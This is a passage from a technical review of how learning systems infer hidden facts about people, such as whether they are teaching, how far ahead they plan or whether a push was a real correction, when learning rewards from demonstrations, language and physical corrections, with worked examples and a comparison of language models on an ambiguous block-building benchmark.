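If people behave like a mixture, a learner that assumes the mixture ought to do better. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner the action mixture as its model of the person, so that its belief changes at each step according to

c_{t+1}(r) ∝ [α H_P(a_t | s_t, r) + (1 − α) H_L(a_t | s_t, r)] c_t(r)

They ran this learner on the walks of the people who were trying to teach and plotted its accuracy against α. It did no better than the original pedagogic learner, although its model fitted these people's behaviour far better. (The text sends readers to a plot of simulated people for this result, but the curve is in the plot about real walks.)

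The paper's introduction describes an experiment in which "the robot estimated how pedagogic each person is", and reports that this makes no difference. The published curve doesn't support that claim because, according to its caption, everyone is assumed to have the same α. The learner therefore estimates nothing about the particular person it is watching. It also treats the person's stance as a new draw at every action, so it can't use their first few steps to interpret later ones.

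Milli and Dragan estimated a weight for each person, but only to create simulated people. Those estimates also required the true reward function, which a robot learning the reward doesn't know. Milli's dissertation repeats the introduction's claim and the curve with a single weight, and adds no learner that estimates a weight for each person.

The experiment therefore rules out one fix, which is to have the learner assume that everybody mixes teaching and acting in the same proportion. Two other fixes remain untested on these walks. The learner could assume each person has a fixed type and infer it along with the reward, or it could infer each person's own α, as Peltola and colleagues' search system did with people who answered yes or no. No published study appears to have inferred each person's type from real people's demonstrations and then checked whether the learner recovered the reward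 function more often.

In the closest work on demonstrations, Losey and O'Malley simulated every person. The joint robot outperformed robots that assumed −1 or +1 for everyone, whether the reward function depended on 4, 8 or 16 features.

That result shows that inference about each person can work when the list of strategies is nearly right. However, the simulated people who didn't fit the list departed from it only by acting at random, which weakens the evidence without biasing it. The teaching group on the coloured tiles may have departed from the models systematically, which could bias a learner towards the wrong reward function.

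In *Analyzing Speaker Strategy in Referential Communication*, McMahan and Stone (2020) fitted a latent-variable model to utterances that people had used to refer to things. Some of the utterances gave systematic evidence that speakers reason in different ways. This suggests that a hidden strategy can be detected in what real people do, but McMahan and Stone were analysing speakers, and a learner that has to recover a reward function faces a further difficulty.

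### Predicting behaviour and inferring the reward

Milli and Dragan's main explanation for the failed repair is that a model can predict what people do better and still be worse for working out what they want. They distinguish two ways of scoring a model m on demonstrations d_i whose true reward functions r_i are known. The *predictive likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations:

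Π_i m(d_i | r_i)

The *inferential likelihood* is the probability that a learner using the model would give to the true reward functions:

Π_i [m(d_i | r_i) P(r_i) / Σ_r m(d_i | r) P(r)]

They prove that the two can disagree by giving an example with two reward functions, θ₁ and θ₂, three possible demonstrations and nine data points. The two models differ only in their predictions under θ₂.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
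|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen under θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen under θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, so no model could predict these nine points better. Its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ (1/3)³, or 0.0033. Model 2's is (2/3)⁴ (1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, a quarter as large.

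For inference, suppose both reward functions have a prior of 1/2. Under either model, x₁ proves θ₁ and x₃ proves θ₂, so those six points contribute a factor of 1 and only the three cases of x₂ affect the comparison. Model 1 gives each reward function a probability of 1/2 after x₂, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives θ₁ a probability of 1/3 and θ₂ a probability of 2/3. The true reward function was θ₁ once and θ₂ twice, so Model 2's inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148, which is higher than Model 1's even though Model 2 is the worse predictor.

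The paper and the dissertation both print (1/3)(2/3)³ for this last figure. That equals 0.099, which is less than 0.125 and would reverse the claim. The data contain only two cases of x₂ under θ₂, so the exponent should be 2, and the claim is correct.

To see where the disagreement comes from, we can rearrange Bayes' rule. For any model,

predictive likelihood = inferential likelihood × Π_i m(d_i) / Π_i P(r_i)

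where m(d) is the probability that the model gives to demonstration d averaged over the reward functions. The prior term is the same for every model. A model can therefore predict better in two ways, by connecting behaviour to rewards more accurately or by being more accurate about which behaviour is common overall. In the example, Model 1 is 4.7 times better at the second and slightly worse at the first.

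In this example, the prior causes the problem. The learner considers the two reward functions equally probable, but θ₂ accounts for six of the nine data points. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, Model 1 would be better at inference too, by 0.148 to 0.128. However, a correct prior is guaranteed to remove the problem only if the rest of the model is also exactly right, and models of people never are.

Suppose a walker likes either grass or pavement, with equal prior probability, and takes the route she likes three times in four. She also dawdles on nine walks in ten, whichever she likes. One model has her pace right but treats her route as a coin toss, and the other does the reverse. Over 20 walks, she takes the grass 15 times and dawdles 18 times. If she likes grass, the pace model gives this behaviour a probability about 115 times as high as the route model does. But the learner's belief stays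 at 1/2 under the pace model, because nothing in that model depends on what she likes. With the route model, the learner becomes almost certain that she likes grass.

Something similar may have happened on the coloured tiles, where people who were teaching revisited tiles far more often than people who weren't. A model that allows for loops will predict the teachers' walks much better, even if it is wrong about what the loops imply for each colour. Milli and Dragan suggest that this difference between prediction and inference may help explain why the pedagogic learner did worse than the literal one with teachers, although the pedagogic model predicted their behaviour better.

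### What this means for a learner that infers the type

A learner that infers the demonstrator's type faces the same problem, because it judges each type by how well that type's model predicts behaviour. Its belief in a type depends on the probability of the demonstrations averaged over reward functions, which is m(d) in the formula above. It will therefore favour a type whose model predicts pace or loops well, even if that model doesn't help infer the reward.

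In the 20-walk example, a learner that starts with an even prior over the two models ends up favouring the pace model by about 230 to 1. It then assigns a probability of 0.502 to the walker liking grass, while the route model alone would have given more than 0.9999. More walks would make the learner more certain of the wrong model.

The limit on how much the robot can lose by hedging doesn't help here, because it holds only if one of the types describes the person correctly. Neither does, since the walker has both a pace and a preference. Adding a third type that includes both would solve the problem. So would a reason to ignore pace, such as knowing that it has nothing to do with the rule the robot is trying to learn.

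This is also a reason for caution about the 70.0% and 89.7%, which are the shares of people whose behaviour each model predicted better. Milli and Dragan don't report the pedagogic learner's accuracy separately for the 70% whom its model fitted, so we can't tell whether it was more accurate with them. If it was, choosing a type for each person would have been worth trying, but if it wasn't, even a perfect method of sorting people by fit would not have helped.

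### Fitting a model for inference

Milli and Dragan consider choosing the model with the highest inferential likelihood, but warn that this optimisation is much trickier, because the denominator sums over all the reward functions. To fit the pedagogic model by prediction, a researcher works out the probability of each walk under the walker's true reward function. To fit it by inference, the researcher also has to work out the walk's probability under every other reward function, for every setting of the teaching weight and the temperature. This is manageable with eight reward functions. If the reward function depends on many continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral that the researcher will usually have to approximate.

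Both kinds of fitting also require demonstrations whose true reward function is known. Ho and colleagues knew it because they told the participants which colours were safe, but a company that collects recordings from people's kitchens would not know the reward functions behind them.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about improving predictive models. They study learners that choose whichever reward parameters make the observed behaviour most probable. They first show that, when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and whose demonstrations still lead the learner far from the true reward. But constructing such a person means changing her behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, and they consider this unlikely in practice.

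Their second result is a guarantee. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̃ the learner's estimate, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, averaged over the states that the person visits. Then, on average over sets of demonstrations,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

The number c comes from assuming that both the person and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural human biases satisfy the assumption, though they give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including some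 with human data, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward.

The guarantee is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example. Hong and colleagues write that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the learned reward, but the formula only sets an upper limit on the error. If a better model lowers the limit from 10 to 5, the actual error could still rise from 2 to 4. Better prediction guarantees a better inference only when the limit falls below the learner's previous error. The theorem also concerns continuous reward parameters, while the learners on the coloured tiles chose among eight separate reward functions.

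A similar limit applies to learners that use Bayes' rule. If the prior is right, the average shortfall in the log of the learner's belief in the truth can't exceed the model's average shortfall in predicting the demonstrations. In the dawdling walker example, the route model's predictions fall short by 0.37 per walk and the pace model's by 0.13. The route model's shortfall is entirely about her pace, so it loses nothing in inference, but on the first walk the pace model's whole 0.13 is a loss in inference.

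### Deviations that neither type covers

Even if the hypothesis about mixed stances is correct, it doesn't explain the result with real people. Milli and Dragan point out that it accounts for a drop of about ten percentage points, which would still leave the pedagogic learner ahead of the literal one, but in the experiment it was slightly behind. They conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal learner performs better under those departures. They consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal learner than its robustness to different values of α.

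Since the deviations are unknown, this is inferred from what the mixture leaves unexplained. People might plan fewer steps ahead than the model does, misjudge what a learner already believes, or signal by conventions such as the swerve. Milli and Dragan's data don't distinguish between these possibilities. The literal learner's lead with the teaching group wasn't significant either, so the data only weakly support the claim that it copes better.

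A literal learner can also do badly with people who depart from its model. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that always assume the person is noisily rational, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Using the wrong model hurt the learner much more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she never considers a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she weighed both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

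## Hidden variables about the person in learning from language and corrections

The learners on the coloured tiles had to infer what people wanted from where they walked. People often tell a machine what they want instead, or correct it by pushing it in the right direction. In both settings, researchers have built learners that do better because they infer something hidden about the person.

### How far ahead a speaker is thinking

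An expert can help a novice pick mushrooms with an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or with a description, such as "green ones are good". Sumers and colleagues proposed that a helpful speaker chooses between the two based on how many choices the listener still has to make, which they call the *horizon*, H. When H is 1, the expert is advising on a single patch of mushrooms, and when H is 10, the novice will go on to nine more patches that the expert can't see.

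In their game, a mushroom's reward is the sum of a value for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and a value for its texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch holds three of the nine possible kinds, and the listener picks one. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, define the value of an utterance u as

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) U_present(u | s, w) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u | w)

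Here w is the list of feature values, which only the speaker knows, and s is the patch in front of them. U_present is the reward that the listener can expect from this patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average reward over all possible patches. The speaker picks an utterance with probability proportional to exp(βU), which is the softmax rule with β as the inverse of the temperature. (The earlier paper leaves out the division by H, so its long-horizon speakers choose more sharply at the same β.)

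Both terms depend on what the listener does with the words. The speaker imagines a literal listener, which obeys an instruction if the mushroom is there and picks at random if it isn't. After a description, this listener rules out every w that contradicts it and then favours the mushrooms with the highest expected reward.

Suppose a patch holds a spotted red, a striped red and a solid blue mushroom, worth 1, −1 and −2. The table applies the formula to three things that the expert could say. (The patch is an invented example.)

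| Utterance | This patch only (H = 1) | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 | Average over all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The instruction is best for this patch, but it helps little afterwards because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The statement about green is useless in this patch because nothing here is green, but it is the most valuable of the three at a horizon of 4 or more.

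Simulated speakers followed the same pattern. At a horizon of 1, speakers limited to instructions earned their listeners 1.75 points per patch, the highest average possible. Speakers who could give either instructions or descriptions gave only descriptions once the horizon exceeded 2. Larger patches favour instructions, because a single description can't always pick out the best of many mushrooms.

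### Inferring the horizon along with the reward

A *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker, much as the pedagogic learner does with its model of a teacher. When it doesn't know the horizon, it uses the same calculation as the type-inferring learner, with the horizon in place of the type:

P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

A listener could assume a horizon, but a wrong assumption can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an expert who is thinking only about the patch above says "take the spotted red one". A listener that assumes a horizon of 10 will conclude that spotted red mushrooms are good anywhere, when this one was only better than two bad ones. Sumers and colleagues simulated speakers with a horizon of 1 and found that a listener assuming a longer horizon overgeneralised and earned less than the literal listener. The pedagogic learner makes a similar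 mistake when it treats a casual walk on the pavement as a lesson.

They then gave the listener a uniform prior over horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. This listener avoided the loss, but it drew more conservative conclusions about the reward than a listener that knew the horizon.

The form of the advice helps this listener infer the speaker's horizon, because short-horizon speakers tend to instruct and long-horizon speakers tend to describe. Suppose the speaker chooses among the three utterances in the table, with β = 3, and the listener already knows the rewards. The instruction is then about 8.5 times as likely to come from a speaker with a horizon of 1 as from one with a horizon of 10. The statement about green is about 170 times as likely to come from the speaker with the longer horizon. The real listener doesn't know the rewards, so it has to infer both the rewards and the horizon from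 the same words and ends up less certain.

### Advice from human guides

Sumers and colleagues tested these listeners on advice from people. They recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant played a mushroom guide and advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. The guide saw the tourist's first patch and knew whether the tourist would visit one, two or four patches in total (the horizon). The guide then chose one utterance from nine instructions and 16 descriptions.

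Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. Nearly all of them used both forms. (The main text puts the number at 96 of the 99, but the appendix lists three guides who only instructed and three who only described, which leaves 93.)

The researchers then measured how much each listener would earn in an average patch after one piece of advice. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error for 25 picks and recorded its regret, the reward it missed compared with always picking the best mushroom.

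| Listener | Reward in an average patch | Regret over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the tourist's H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the theory perfectly. For example, a guide who knows that a tourist will visit four patches may still think mainly about the first, and only a listener that infers the horizon can allow for this. On regret, however, the listener that knew the horizon did better by 0.12. They think this is because the listener that infers the horizon remains more uncertain, as it did in the simulations.

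The differences between the best listeners are small. The evidence for them is weaker than the published significance levels imply, because the tests treat the 2,772 utterances as independent, although each guide produced 28 of them. The researchers also chose β = 3 because it suited the two best listeners on the same data. Their advantage over the literal listener is better supported, since both earned at least 0.85 at every whole-number value of β from 1 to 10.

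Assuming a long horizon did better than assuming a short one, which seems to contradict the simulations. But about two thirds of the tourists were going on to further patches, so a horizon of 4 was a reasonable guess. The averages also combine all the tourists, so they could hide a loss on those who visited only one patch.

### Where the pragmatic listener gained and lost

The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions, so the gain came entirely from instructions.

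The gain on instructions is large partly because the literal listener is a weak baseline, which follows an instruction without inferring anything about the reward. Even "take the spotted green one", which names the best mushroom, earns it only 0.75 in an average patch. A pragmatic listener can infer from the same instruction that green and spotted are both good.

The literal learner on the coloured tiles already inferred rewards from behaviour, so it is closer to the listener that assumes a horizon of 1. This listener takes an instruction as evidence of which mushroom is best in the current patch. Inferring the horizon improved on that listener by 0.11 and on the better of the two fixed assumptions by 0.03.

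The loss on descriptions comes from an error in the model of the speaker. The modelled speaker chooses statements to raise the tourist's reward, whether or not they are true. In the example patch, "spotted is worth 2" is false but would earn the literal listener 0.99, compared with 0.77 for the true statement. The false statement earns more because the listener's choices are noisy, and a higher number makes it pick the spotted mushroom more reliably. A listener that expects such speakers treats a stated value as only a rough guide, so when it hears "spotted is worth 1", it still considers 2 plausible.

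Real guides almost always told the truth, though the attention checks may have encouraged this by excluding people who kept choosing false values. The pragmatic listener therefore gave too little weight to accurate statements. Inferring the horizon couldn't fix this, because the model treats speakers as indifferent to truth at every horizon.

A listener that took descriptions literally and interpreted instructions pragmatically would have averaged about 0.97, judging from the published gains. That estimate comes from the same data that revealed the problem, so the average might be lower with new guides. Sumers and colleagues suggest a more general fix of modeling speakers who value both truth and the listener's reward.

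### A horizon is different from a type

Milli and Dragan identified the risk of assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't, and Sumers and colleagues present the unknown horizon as a way to reduce it. But the horizon is a different variable from the type, because it measures how widely a speaker means her advice to apply. Even a speaker with a horizon of 1 chooses her words for their effect on the listener, which a literal demonstrator never does.

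Suppose a walker says "cross here" to the robot beside the lawn. The robot may be unsure whether she means this lawn or all the lawns in the park, which is a question about her horizon. If it instead hears her tell herself "I'll cross here", it has to infer whether she was speaking to it at all, which is a question about her type. No horizon in the robot's prior represents a person talking to herself.

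The mushroom experiment shows that a learner can benefit from inferring how a cooperative person is communicating. It doesn't test whether a learner can tell cooperative communication from ordinary behaviour, because every participant was giving advice.

### Corrections that fit no candidate

Unlike the listeners in the mushroom game, a robot in someone's home may not know which features matter, in which case none of its candidate reward functions is right. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, using a robot arm that people correct by pushing it.

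Suppose the arm is carrying a cup and the person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. If her push also lowers the arm a little, a standard learner infers that she wants the cup lower and keeps it low for the rest of the task.

Bobu and colleagues' robot first estimates how efficient the person's push was by comparing it with the smallest push that would have caused the same change in the features the robot knows about. If she wanted the cup lower, she would probably have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she wanted something else.

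The model expresses this as an estimate of how precisely the person acts:

β̂ = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is her push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions of a push. As with the mushroom speakers, a higher β means less random behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that a push has two dimensions and only the downward part changes the height. If she pushes 3 units down and 0.5 sideways, the squared sizes of u and u* are 9.25 and 9, and β̂ is 4. If she pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, they are 25 and 9, and β̂ is about 0.06.

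The robot then estimates the probability q that the push was *relevant*, meaning that the person was correcting something the robot knows about. It combines β̂ with the size and direction of the change in features, and updates its weights by

θ_new = θ − α q (Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

where θ is the list of weights on the features, α is a learning rate, and the bracket is the difference between the features of the pushed path and those of the planned one. At q = 1, this is the standard update. At q = 0, the robot goes along with the push but learns nothing from it.

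Ideally, the robot would infer β and θ together, as with type and reward. Bobu and colleagues found this too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing it, because the weights are continuous. They split the problem into two quick steps by using a yes-or-no variable for relevance.

The second step requires knowing what relevant and irrelevant pushes look like. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one aspect of the arm's movement while the robot wasn't learning. They then analysed the recordings with different features removed from the robot's list, so the same push could count as relevant or irrelevant. Relevant pushes had significantly higher β̂ than irrelevant ones, whose values were close to zero. The irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a standard learner would have learned something wrong from them.

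In the main experiment, 12 participants corrected a robot that held a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that they were correcting. Regret measured how far the arm's path was from the desired one. When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the new method than with the standard update (p = 0.001). The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported that the new method caused less unintended learning. With 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, the study could have missed a modest loss from the new method when the robot had the feature.

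Unlike the literal and pedagogic learners, this method has a safeguard for people who fit none of the robot's models. However, efficiency is an imperfect sign of relevance. If a person with a weak grip pushes at an awkward angle when she only wants the cup lower, the robot will learn too little from her. If someone else pushes straight down to keep the cup away from a shelf the robot doesn't know about, her push will look perfectly efficient, and the robot will wrongly learn that she wants the cup near the table.

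The walker who always takes the pavement out of habit causes the same problem in the lawn example. Suppose the type-inferring learner adds a third type, a person who picks either route at random whatever the rule, and gives each type a prior of 1/3. After the habitual walker takes the pavement ten times, the learner's belief that grass is allowed is about 0.001, compared with 0.0005 without the extra type. The third type hardly helps because "grass is forbidden" explains her walks perfectly, and the learner can discount behaviour as random only when its other explanations fit poorly.

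Bobu and colleagues also point out that their robot ignores corrections it can't explain, and that ideally it would identify the missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a journal paper, extends the idea from corrections to demonstrations, again with a robot arm.

### Speakers who leave things out

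Speakers say less when they expect their listener to infer more. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) simulated speakers who had to point out one of several coloured shapes and were penalised for every word. Speakers who expected a more sophisticated listener used fewer words. Even a pragmatic listener then became less accurate, dropping from 85.6% to 81.2%, because it had learned the words' meanings imperfectly. The middle step of Milli and Dragan's ranking can therefore also fail on accuracy when the person wants to save effort.

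A listener that knows which speakers leave out only obvious details could fill in those details itself and ask the other speakers for clarification. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tests whether language models do this. Its benchmark, Build What I Mean, gives a model written instructions for stacking coloured blocks on a grid. Some instructions omit the colour or number of blocks, as in "stack three red blocks here, then stack two blocks beside them". The natural guess is that the two blocks are also red.

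Each session has two speakers, and each gives 20 instructions, 12 of them incomplete. The natural guess about what is missing is always right for "Pragmatic Pia" but right on only four of the 12 for "Literal Lisa". Lisa is addressing the builder, so she isn't a literal demonstrator in the sense used so far, but her omissions are unreliable. After each structure, the model is told what the speaker wanted.

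In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 lower. On complete instructions, the ratings stayed high for both speakers, so the models were less confident with Lisa only when she left something out. Gemini's lower confidence with Lisa also partly carried over to Pia when Pia came second.

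In the other experiment, the models could ask one question per structure instead of rating their confidence. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The answers were always correct, so asking should net 5 points. Guessing earns more on average only if the guess is right more than 75% of the time. A good builder should therefore learn to trust Pia and question Lisa.

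| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had fallen most for Lisa, asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from both speakers. On the 24 incomplete instructions, a builder that made no mistakes in placing blocks would earn 80 points by always guessing, 120 by always asking, and 180 by trusting Pia and asking Lisa.

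The paper reports 168 questions, which implies about four sessions per model, so Claude's extra question to Lisa could easily be chance. Bila and colleagues also chose these models partly because their confidence responded to ambiguity. They left out Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1, whose ratings were always near the maximum, so the share of models that detect an unreliable speaker may be lower than two in three. Newer models may do better.

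People appear to adapt more than the models do. In an earlier human version of the task, 40 participants asked no questions, and another 40 asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' because participants got no answers and lost no points for asking.

At the end of a session, the models described Pia's instructions as easier to follow than Lisa's. They had detected a difference between the speakers, but they wrongly attributed it to Lisa leaving out more information, when both speakers left out the same amount.

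Build What I Mean tests how models follow instructions and doesn't require them to infer a reward function, but it does separate detecting a hidden fact about a person from using it. A learner that infers a person's type and maximises expected reward uses its belief about the type automatically, because that belief is part of the expected-reward calculation. A language model, however, can report that it is unsure and then act as if it were sure.

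### What the coloured tiles lacked

The mushroom guides chose from a list that the learner knew in full, as did Yuan and colleagues' students with their ten arrows. The guides' choice between instructing and describing was also good evidence of the horizon, whereas a teacher and a non-teacher on the coloured tiles might take the same path. The listener's model predicted the main change in the guides' behaviour, from instructing to describing, but did not predict their honesty.

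Bobu and colleagues had examples of people whose behaviour didn't fit the robot arm's features, because they created the mismatch by removing a feature. Milli and Dragan had no such examples for the people on the tiles. Their learners also counted every step as evidence about the eight reward functions. They didn't test a learner that gave less weight to steps that no reward function explains, such as an odd loop, and such a learner might have ranked the eight differently.

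The block builders received feedback after every structure and interacted with each speaker 20 times. With similar feedback, a learner on the tiles could have checked whether interpreting a demonstrator's detours as teaching led to the right reward function, and changed how it interpreted her next walk. But the language models also had this feedback and didn't use it well.

The mushroom guides and the block speakers were all addressing the machine. Bobu and colleagues come closest to the question of type, because they allow that a person who pushed the robot's arm may not have meant to correct it. Their robot treats such a push the same as a deliberate correction about something its model leaves out, so it never has to tell them apart.
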